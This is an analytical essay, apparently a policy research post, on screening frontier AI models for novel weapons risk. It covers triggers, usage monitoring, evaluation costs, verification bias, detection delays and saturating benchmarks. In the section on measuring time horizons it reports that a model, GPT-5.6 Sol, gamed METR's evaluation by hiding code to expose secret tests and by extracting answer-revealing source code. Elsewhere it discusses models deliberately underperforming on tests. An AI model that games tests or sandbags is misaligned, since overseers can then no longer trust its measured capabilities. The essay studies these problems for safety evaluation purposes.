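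The verdict also depends on how Anthropic worded the CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing world-leading experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-funded expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and that it might already replace top experts in a few areas. Microsoft's framework rates a model High if it can meaningfully help an expert develop and deliver a novel weapon, and requires further review and safeguards before such a model is released. The same evidence would quite likely have put Mythos 5 at that level. A team with its own idea for a weapon may not need a model with original ideas, so a threshold based on speeding up experts seems more suitable for unknown weapons than one based on replacing them.

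In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 either. In its August Risk Report, the company still rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", but with substantial uncertainty, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

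MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the September verdict depended heavily on tests run with people. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Human tests are probably the right choice for a question about judgement and originality, but they are hard to repeat exactly, so a small difference between models may come from the panel rather than the model.

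Anthropic could run this assessment because specialists in biological and chemical threats already exist. A developer could copy the harmless half of the programme in a field that has never produced a weapon, but would have no experts for the half that assesses weapons risk.

### Watching how people use the model

Where nobody can write a test, a developer can release the model and monitor its use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests monitoring may be especially valuable for new kinds of capability, because a developer can see which tasks the model helps with and how people fit it into their work. Monitoring also covers fields the developer didn't think to review.

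Companies already do this for known threats. Automatic classifiers check conversations as they happen and block some of them, while investigators look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. The only case involving the Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. People may have avoided these stronger models because of their safeguards, or misused them without being caught, and a list of disrupted cases can't show which.

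A classifier that looks for known dangerous topics would not recognise an unknown weapon. A developer would have to watch for signs that don't depend on the topic, such as these:

- Users get useful results on research problems that the model failed in testing.
- Skilled use of the model in one field rises sharply, perhaps after somebody connects it to a new tool.
- A user combines research on a harmful effect with questions about spreading it or avoiding detection.
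- Somebody works hard to get around the safeguards in a field with no known hazard.

Any of these could prompt a new assessment of the field concerned. The first two signs are about the model's ability and would matter even if every user were honest. The other two are about intent, so they also warrant investigating the account. It would help to set the levels before release, because afterwards the developer will always have a commercial reason to explain a warning away.

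Dangerous conversations will be extremely rare. Suppose people have ten million research conversations with Heron in a month, and ten of them concern a new weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 flags, only nine of them correct. Reading conversations at random works even less well. A reviewer who read 3,000 and found nothing could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in a thousand was dangerous, so there could still be as many as about 10,000 a month. Monitoring is therefore much better at showing what a model can do than at finding people who misuse it, because thousands of ordinary conversations show the model's capabilities.

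Monitoring also works only where it is switched on. Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A monitoring system that is off produces no alerts, just like one with nothing to report. Developers can tell the two apart by regularly sending test conversations through every route people use to reach the model.

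Monitoring is hardest when a model's weights are openly released, because anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations, block them or withdraw the model. Researchers publish what they achieve with open models, and the Forum considers these models especially useful for learning how a wider community uses a capability, but somebody building a weapon won't publish their work. A developer that plans to release weights therefore can't substitute monitoring for tests, and has to finish its follow-up before release. People who steal the weights of a closed model are just as hard to observe.

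Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Investigators can only look for patterns across weeks if the company keeps the conversations, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. A laboratory with unpublished results or a patent to file has good reason to refuse such terms. Strict retention rules could therefore drive away the users from whose work the developer would learn most about what a model can do at the edge of a field. Microsoft says that it weighs safety and security goals against legal and privacy considerations, and it also plans to share some models with groups of trusted users before general release. Studying users who volunteer to be observed seems the better way to learn about a model's abilities, but it won't catch attackers, who are unlikely to volunteer.

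### Study without restriction?

In a pure two-stage design, crossing the trigger leads only to further study. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this in biology, saying developers should use the main industry threshold chiefly to decide whether further assessment or safeguards are needed. Information from a model may not be enough to build a weapon, so crossing the threshold doesn't show that the model is too dangerous to release.

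Other policies impose obligations earlier. Microsoft applies baseline security to any model that enters the first stage, whatever it scores. This limits who can access the weights but doesn't restrict users. Microsoft restricts release only if the deeper assessment finds a high or critical risk, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

METR's template goes further by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the evaluation can't rule out a key hazardous capability, the developer must add the safeguards for that capability or halt development and deployment until it can. This is demanding but workable for a defined capability, because testers can show that the model fails at a prerequisite task. But nobody can rule out that a model could help with a weapon no one has described, so applying the rule to unknown weapons would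 permanently stop every strong model. A developer that borrows the rule therefore has to limit it to named capabilities.

There is a good case for letting a high score trigger further study but not automatic restrictions. Automatic restrictions would hold back many safe models and give developers a reason to avoid high scores. A company that expects to lose months of sales if its model reaches 60 points has little incentive to look for better prompts, like those that raised Heron's score from 52 to 67. The company would have much less to lose from an honest measurement if a score of 67 led only to a review.

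If Heron is dangerous, each week of unrestricted access during the review gives people another chance to misuse it. Provisional limits reduce that risk and give the developer a reason to finish the review promptly, whereas a company whose model is already earning money can let the review drag on. The Frontier Model Forum describes a compromise in which developers add safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result and continue testing during a limited release.

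Anthropic similarly released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it offer the model to people in other fields, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* explains. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked questions went to an older and weaker Claude model, so biologists still got answers. But the filter blocked far more than dangerous work, and Mowshowitz calls its breadth "sometimes comically" wide. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It had judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but imposed these limits because it was uncertain about that judgment.

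The case for limiting a model until follow-up tests are done depends largely on whether the developer can undo the release. Let *p* be the chance that the model is hazardous, *h* the expected harm per week if it is hazardous and freely available, and *c* the value lost in each week of a limit. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a limit lasting *t* weeks prevents an expected harm of *pht* and loses *ct* in value, so it is worthwhile if *ph* > *c*. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, and the harm continues for the model's useful life of *T* weeks. Waiting for the follow-up then prevents an expected harm of *phT*, and is worthwhile if *ph* > *ct*/*T*. With a four-week review and a useful life of two years, *t*/*T* is 4/104, so the expected weekly harm needed to justify waiting is 1/26 of that needed to justify limiting a hosted model.

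This assumes that the review always finds a hazard, that the developer acts on it at once, and that harm is spread evenly over time. If the review finds only half of all hazards, the factor falls to 13. A single catastrophe in the first week would strengthen the case for limiting hosted models, since withdrawing a model can't reverse harm already done. Still, the difference between the two kinds of release is large enough that it would remain even if these assumptions were only roughly right.

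It therefore seems reasonable to require baseline security for every model in the screen, withhold open weights until the follow-up is complete, and let hosted models launch with monitoring unless the early results are worrying. Any further limit should cover only the fields under review and have an end date. The end date matters most for unknown weapons, because reviewers may never be able to say whether the model is dangerous. Without an end date, a limit meant to last four weeks could stay in place for years without evidence to support it. Anyone who wants to extend the limit past that date should have to cite a finding from the follow-up or a specific test that is still running.

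## What two stages save and what they miss

A screen saves money and specialists' time if it costs much less than the follow-up assessment and most models don't need the follow-up. In exchange, the developer accepts that the screen will miss some hazardous models. Companies rarely publish what they spend on weapons-risk assessments, but many benchmark prices are public, as are a few cost figures for studies that involve people.

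### What a screen costs

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete a relative capability assessment within days because it uses mostly automated benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise questions. The Forum gives no prices, but other sources report what some evaluations cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article, collects the costs of running common benchmarks. *EarthVerse* (2026) reports the cost of testing ten models on scientific tasks about Earth systems and natural hazards. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives costs for a set of unsolved mathematics problems, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them for games whose rules the model must work out.

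| Benchmark | What one run covers | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing 45 published papers | $2 to $510 |
| RE-Bench | Seven machine-learning engineering problems | $140 to $840, processor time only |
| GAIA | 165 assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| EarthVerse | Scientific tasks about the Earth | $43 to $3,272 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |
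| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved mathematics problems | Roughly $20,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games with unexplained rules | $17,332 to $49,791 for GPT-6 Astra |

Most of the spread in cost within a benchmark comes from the price of the model and the software that runs it. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of testing one agent on a whole set of benchmarks at about $800. On one coding benchmark in that set, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32. Testing in a dozen sciences, at EarthVerse's price for each, would cost a developer about $39,000 for Claude Fable 5 and about $500 for the cheapest model on the list.

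These prices are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that discrepancies in accounting for stored prompts had led to a published cost of $489 for a run that actually cost about $42.

Spending more on a test doesn't reliably produce a better measurement. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% for $40,705 in ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% for $18,817 in software that used OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. If the threshold for follow-up were 60%, the more expensive run would not have triggered a follow-up assessment.

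Repeated runs also raise the cost. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks once cost about $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. Hugging Face recommends repeats because agents are unreliable. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. A business needs consistency, but a weapon-maker can discard failed attempts, so a screen for hazardous ability should use repeats to find out whether a model ever succeeds.

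Developers can cut the cost by running fewer tasks. On ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have reduced the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. The savings on agent benchmarks are much smaller. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. When agents ran in unfamiliar software, the best short tests still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but they explained only 65% of the variation in full scores. A short test can therefore show that Wren is weaker than Heron, but it's a poor way to decide whether a model has reached 60 points. It also leaves out the hardest tasks, where an unusual strength would be most likely to show.

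A better compromise is to start with a short test and run the full one only when the result is close to the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers already begin with part of a benchmark in this way.

### What a cheap run misses

Epoch AI's mathematics test shows how much can depend on the budget. Its 68 problems come from a long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were unsolved when Epoch AI put the test together. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A computer checked the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

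Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more problems. Each new solution cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ruled them out. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run. Astra has now solved five problems, but only two of them in the benchmark run.

Two solutions were still enough to set Astra apart from the other models. A screen only has to find enough capability to trigger the follow-up. But a model that could solve only the three problems that needed a larger budget would have scored zero, like the four weaker models. This is a good reason to occasionally test a few models with a much larger budget, to see whether the usual limit hides any capabilities.

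### What a follow-up costs

Trials with people are far more expensive. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices four hours of training in using language models, then paid them by the hour during an eight-week laboratory trial, with a bonus for completing it. At an assumed $25 an hour, hourly pay alone would have cost about $306,000 if each novice attended ten hours a week. The laboratory, materials and staff would have added to that.

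GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, says the main barrier to more such trials is a shortage of talent, especially people who are excellent at running operations, so money may not be the main obstacle. It recommends dedicated teams and a new trial every six months, separate from any one product, because long studies don't fit companies' release schedules. It also predicts that trials for many other serious threats will be substantially harder to design. Studies with experts are the relevant ones for unknown weapons, and the paper recommends that researchers start piloting them now.

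The delay before results appear is itself a drawback. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. The laboratory trial with novices ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a plan for independent biosafety and national security experts to review all the results before publication and decide when to release them.

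Smaller studies can be cheap. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts performs on a virology test. ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 for a 90-minute session of games, so 500 people attending one session each would have cost $57,500 before bonuses. Almost anyone can test a game, but a follow-up on weapons risk requires specialists, some of whom need a security clearance to discuss the subject. Few such people exist, many already work for governments, and a company can't train more in the weeks before a release.

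Delay can easily cost more than the tests. Suppose a company loses $1 million for each week it holds a model back. A two-week follow-up that costs $500,000 to run then costs $2.5 million in total. The company can avoid most of that cost by launching a hosted model during the review, if it accepts the risk of doing so.

### Forty models, four of them hazardous

Let *C₁* be the cost of screening one model, *C₂* the cost of a follow-up, and *f* the share of models that the screen flags. The expected cost per model is

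*C₁* + *f* · *C₂*

The chance of finding a hazardous model depends on three things: the screen has to flag the model, the developer has to look in the right field, and the follow-up has to recognise the hazard. If *s₁* is the sensitivity of the screen, *q* the chance that the right field is among those tested, and *s₂* the sensitivity of a follow-up in the right field, the overall sensitivity is

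*s₁* · *q* · *s₂*

This assumes that the three are independent.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 40 models, 4 of which are hazardous. The screen costs $20,000 per model and flags 90% of the hazardous models and 25% of the rest. A follow-up costs $500,000 and detects a hazardous model 80% of the time. On average, the screen flags 3.6 hazardous models and 9 harmless ones, so *f* is 12.6/40, or 31.5%.

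| | Two stages | Follow-up for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups | 12.6 | 40 |
| Total cost | $7.1 million | $20 million |
| Hazardous models found if *q* = 1 | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| Hazardous models found if *q* = 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.60 |

If the developer always tests the right field, two stages save $12.9 million and miss 0.32 more hazardous models, or about $40 million saved per extra miss. If each week of delay also costs $1 million, as above, the saving rises to about $212 million per extra miss.

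Saving $40 million could still be a bad bargain. Suppose each missed model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to $100 billion of harm that a follow-up would have prevented. Each miss then costs $100 million on average, which is more than the savings, so a developer that could afford to test every model should do so.

Few developers have that choice, because they can't hire enough specialists. A developer with only enough specialists for 12.6 follow-ups will find about one hazardous model if it picks models at random, and 2.88 if it uses a screen to pick them. This seems to be a better argument for screening than the money it saves.

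A screen also reduces the number of false verdicts. If the follow-up wrongly flags 10% of harmless models as hazardous, testing all 40 models produces 3.6 false verdicts, while two-stage screening produces 0.9. Each false verdict could hold back a useful product or start a dispute that takes more of the specialists' time.

The developer can also change the trigger. The table adds two triggers with assumed flag rates and keeps *q* at 1. The last column shows the cost of each additional hazardous model found, compared with the row above.

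| Trigger | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Total cost | Hazardous models found | Cost per extra find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 10% | $4.0 million | 2.24 | – |
| Middle | 90% | 25% | $7.1 million | 2.88 | $4.8 million |
| Low | 97% | 50% | $11.7 million | 3.10 | $21 million |
| No screen | 100% | 100% | $20 million | 3.20 | $86 million |

A developer worried about misses should lower the trigger threshold before abandoning the screen. At these prices, screening saves money over running the targeted assessment on every model only if it flags fewer than 96% of them.

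### The right field matters more than a better screen

When *q* is 0.5, half of the hazardous models that reach the follow-up are tested in the wrong fields. A perfect screen would raise the number found from 1.44 to 1.60. Raising *q* to 0.56 would have about the same effect, and raising it to 1 would double the number found. The three factors multiply, so a 10% relative improvement in any of them has the same effect, but a screen that already catches 90% of hazardous models can improve by only about 11%.

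Testing every model doesn't solve this problem, because the extra follow-ups would cover the same wrong fields. A better use for the money is to test more fields for each flagged model. With the same $20 million, the developer could screen all 40 models and spend about $1.5 million on each one flagged, enough to test three times as many fields.

The earlier example of a panel that ranks forty fields shows how much this would help. If the ranking is worthless, reviewing eight fields gives *q* = 20%, and reviewing 24 gives 60%. Testing every model in eight fields then finds 0.64 hazardous models, while two stages with 24 fields find 1.73. If the ranking is good, reviewing the extra fields raises *q* from 60% to 80%, and the two approaches find 1.92 and 2.30 hazardous models. Two stages find more for the same budget in both cases, provided that each field costs about the same to review and the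 developer can find specialists for the extra ones.

### When both stages fail on the same models

The formula assumes that the two stages fail independently, which is probably wrong. The screen and the follow-up could both underestimate a model that deliberately underperforms, or one that needs a tool the testers don't have or better prompts than they know how to write.

In the example, the screen misses 10% of hazardous models and the follow-up misses 20%. If *c* is the covariance between the two outcomes, the share that both would catch is *s₁s₂* + *c*. With these sensitivities, *c* can range from −0.02 to 0.08. The table shows the results for *q* = 1.

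| Overlap between the failures | Found by two stages | Found by testing every model | Models a follow-up would catch after the screen missed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 | 3.20 | 0.40 |
| As expected by chance | 2.88 | 3.20 | 0.32 |
| As large as possible | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |

The screen looks better when the follow-up would miss the same models, because the developer loses nothing by not testing them. But both designs still miss 0.8 hazardous models, and half of those now pass both stages. Spending more on follow-ups of the same kind wouldn't find them.

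The 80% sensitivity may not hold for models the screen misses, because a developer normally runs follow-ups only on flagged models and would measure sensitivity only on those. The follow-up might catch 80% of the hazardous models that the screen flags and none of those that the screen misses. Testing every model would then cost $12.9 million more than two-stage screening and find the same 2.88 hazardous models.

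The remedy is to make the stages fail for different reasons. Separate teams can write their own prompts and use different tools, and the follow-up can include both automated tasks and tests in which people work with the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers have begun to cross-check models' answers and analyse their reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also suggests that an unexpectedly low score may warrant more thorough testing. A two-stage screen could easily add a second trigger for models that score well below the level expected from their training compute and the results of related models.

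### The misses that nobody counts

Nobody running a two-stage screen knows *s₁*, because the developer follows up only the models that the first stage flags. Every hazardous model it finds is therefore one that the first stage caught, and a sensitivity calculated from its own records would be 100%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when only patients with a positive first test go on to have the definitive one, so nobody learns how many of the others were ill.

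Two very different situations can produce the same records:

| | Good screen | Poor screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models among the 40 | 4 | 8 |
| Sensitivity of the screen | 90% | 45% |
| Share of harmless models flagged | 25% | 28% |
| Models flagged | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Hazardous models confirmed | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Hazardous models that pass the screen | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The developer sees only the number of models flagged and the number confirmed, which are the same in both columns, even though the poor screen lets through eleven times as many hazardous models. More years of the same data wouldn't reveal the difference, because the hazardous models that a screen lets through never get a follow-up.

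An AI developer can't rely on public use to test its screen, because that would mean waiting for a new weapon to appear. Public use might eventually reveal some of the misses, and for most products that would be a reasonable check.

### Three clean audits

Auditing a sample of unflagged models directly addresses verification bias. Three audits would add $1.5 million to the $7.1 million cost, and the developer might mistake three clean results for proof that the screen works.

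Three clean audits are very weak evidence that the models that passed the screen are safe. About 27 models passed. Even if the follow-up never missed a hazard and 16 of the 27 were hazardous, a random sample of three would come out clean more than 5% of the time. If the follow-up catches 80% of hazardous models when it tests the right field, and the developer picks the right field only half the time, it has a 40% chance of recognising a hazardous model. All three audits would then come out clean 22% of the time (0.6³) even if every model that passed were hazardous.

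Three clean results also can't show whether a developer has the good screen or the poor one in the table above. With *q* = 1, they would occur 97% of the time with the good screen and 66% of the time with the poor one. A developer that initially considered the two equally likely should now estimate a 59% chance that it has the good screen.

A developer would need 74 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of unflagged models are hazardous, because 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 0.05. At $500,000 each, the audits would cost $37 million, almost three times what the screen saved. The developer could spread them over many years, but the models would change, and results for the oldest would be weak evidence about the newest.

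A single bad result is much more informative. If one of three randomly chosen models turns out to be hazardous, the simplest estimate is that a third of the 27 are. That estimate is extremely rough, but the screen has missed at least one hazardous model, and the developer should find out why before relying on it again. An audit sample can therefore show that the screen has failed, but a developer shouldn't cite a clean sample as evidence of safety.

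A developer can find more misses per audit by choosing unflagged models that are more likely to be misses, such as those just below the trigger, with one unusually high score, or with specialised training data. The results would not represent all unflagged models, so at least some of the sample should still be chosen at random.

The developer can also estimate the screen's sensitivity more cheaply by training copies of an ordinary model to be very good at one harmless specialised skill each, then checking whether the screen flags them. Screening 20 such copies would cost $400,000, less than one follow-up, although training them would cost extra. If the screen flagged 18, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Three audits could not give nearly as precise an estimate. But someone has to choose the skills, so the test can't measure how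 well the screen detects a strength that nobody thought of.

### How late a warning can come

The analysis so far has treated each model as either hazardous or not. But capabilities grow from one model to the next, so tests can detect a danger too late. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. The best AI system has a true level *y*, which nobody can see and which rises over time. The developer's estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger. It can be too low but never too high, because the model has no false positives. How thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale depends on a detection rate *k*. If *k* is constant, the chance that the tests have not yet noticed that the system is past a threshold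 *y** is

e^(−*k*(*y* − *y**))

The chance of a miss falls as the system moves further past the threshold, because it can pass more of the tests. Once the system is well up the scale, the estimate is also below the true level by about 1/*k* on average, a gap Bova and colleagues call the bias.

In their main example, the threshold is at level 5 and danger rises by one level per step. Setting *k* to 2 for thorough testing and 0.5 for thin testing reproduces their results. The delays cover only cases where the tests eventually detect the crossing.

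| Tests | Average delay | Chance of missing the crossing altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Thin at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Thorough up to level 6, very thin above it | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Thin up to level 6, very thin above it | 1.27 steps | 40% |

If each step is one release and releases come every four months, a delay of 1.5 steps is half a year. The delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because the tests in the last row miss many late cases completely. If the threshold lies in the region with very thin tests, the chance of a miss rises above 80%.

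Putting all the effort into tests beyond the threshold doesn't work well either. The developer would notice the crossing about one step later than with even coverage. Until then, it would badly underestimate the danger, which would leave it little time to prepare.

For an unknown weapon, part of the scale has no direct tests. Bova and colleagues consider such a gap and find that the chance of detection stays at zero until the system reaches the next tested part. A general research screen can show the developer that capabilities are rising and that someone should be writing tests for the levels ahead, but it doesn't fill the gap.

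Competition makes delays worse in the simulations. Developers spend heavily on tests at first, then cut back as pressure to release grows. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, so the danger seems well understood, but the estimate becomes heavily biased just past the threshold. A good record of past estimates would therefore be weak evidence that the next one is right.

The model also assumes that new tests fail independently of old ones. If they do, doubling thin coverage from *k* = 0.5 to *k* = 1 would cut the chance of missing the crossing from about 8% to 0.7%. If the new tests miss the same things as the old ones, the chance stays at about 8%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out detection rates from real evaluations. Nobody knows the real value of *k*, so their figures are best used to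 compare testing strategies.

### Dividing the budget

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe levels. A developer that tests only near its current estimate will fall further behind, because each new estimate starts from one that was already too low. One that tests only for a distant threshold can't see the trend, and may discover that serious harm was possible well below that threshold. Waiting makes both problems harder to fix, because the developer has less time to write the tests and less information about what they should target.

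Later work on testing budgets instead aims to help companies choose a good agent at a reasonable price. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* treats the choice of a coding agent as a decision under a limited budget. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts a task's outcome before the agent has finished, to save money, since one pass through a coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200. Early prediction could be risky in a screen for unusual abilities, though. GPT-6 Astra took 15 and 16 hours to solve its two Erdős problems in the official run, and a predictor trained on weaker models, all of which had failed, might well have stopped it in the first hour.

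In the example with 40 models, a developer with $20 million could spend $800,000 on the screen, $400,000 on screening specially trained copies and $1.5 million on three random audits. That would leave $17.3 million for the 12.6 flagged models, or about $1.4 million each, more than two and a half times the cost of the original follow-up. Most of the extra money should go to testing more fields.

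## When every frontier model crosses the line

A trigger helps a developer choose which models to assess further only if some models stay below it. In the example with 40 models, 4 of them hazardous, a flagged model had a 29% chance of being hazardous, compared with 10% for a model picked at random. If all 40 cross the trigger, a flagged model's chance falls to 10%. The screen's sensitivity is then 100%, because it flags everything, but the developer knows no more about whether any one model is hazardous than before the test. The developer also needs specialists for 40 follow-ups instead of 12 or 13.

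### How quickly the tests fill up

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

Epoch AI corrected the problem set before that last result, so the corrections may explain some of the rise, but they can't explain most of it. Even if half of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 10% of the rest. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain the earlier gains. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in use at the time, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had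 withheld.

If a developer had set its trigger at 50% in July 2025, ten times the best score at the time, all four leading models in OpenAI's comparison would have crossed it within 14 months. The comparison, which the software company Vellum reproduces, gives 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unexplained rules. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the benchmark saturated because the model scored 99.9% with the company's own memory features.

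Even a test designed to stay difficult may soon stop distinguishing between new frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route of attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Used as a trigger, Zero Energy would have gone straight from flagging no models to flagging every new OpenAI flagship.

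### What this does to written triggers

Crossing the early-2024 levels in METR's template shows only that a new model isn't nearly three years behind. This is a limited problem because the compute and time rules apply instead after the first crossing. METR also lets a developer change the levels if a committee approves the change at least two weeks in advance and the developer publishes it in a changelog.

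Microsoft has to replace benchmarks as scores rise, because its rule requires that the best models typically score below 70%. FrontierMath Tier 4 would have qualified when the best score was 38%, but it no longer does. ARC-AGI-3 qualifies if Microsoft counts the 62.7% score from the standard software, but not if it counts the 99.9% score with OpenAI's features. Replacing benchmarks keeps the tests hard, but it doesn't make the trigger more selective among leading models, because Microsoft sends any model with frontier capabilities to the deeper assessment and leading models have those capabilities by definition. The company designed the screen mainly to exempt its many models built for speed and efficiency from the deeper assessment.

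More frontier models are also meeting the triggers for named threats. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its new models meet the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. The two models differ only on AI self-improvement, where Astra meets the High level and Sol doesn't.

Models can also reach a trigger sooner than expected, even one set far above their current capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, looked much too high for a screen. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before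 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### One model with three scores

A trigger also fails if testers can't tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.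 The last column applies a hypothetical trigger of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

If the horizon doubles every four months, as METR's original series suggested, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about 18 months of progress. At the lowest figure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. At the highest, it would be far ahead of both.

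METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That was a reasonable judgement, but because the independent measurement had failed, it relied partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

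Cheating should count as failure in a research screen, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it could work it out. But cheating of this kind takes skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the developer should report it separately as a reason for a cyber follow-up. The developer should then close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks, since adjusting the score can't show how the model would have done without cheating.

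Ordinary settings can also move a score across a trigger. In ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Models can also score below their real ability, by accident or on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that METR checked GPT-5 for this by having an AI review the model's reasoning.

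### Keeping the trigger for everyone else

Even if every frontier model crosses the trigger, it may still help identify which other models need a weapons-risk assessment. Companies release many small, cheap models. In one week in October 2026, for example, PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* listed free models from Nvidia and Liquid AI that run on ordinary computers and phones. Few of these small models need an assessment, and nobody has enough specialists to assess them all.

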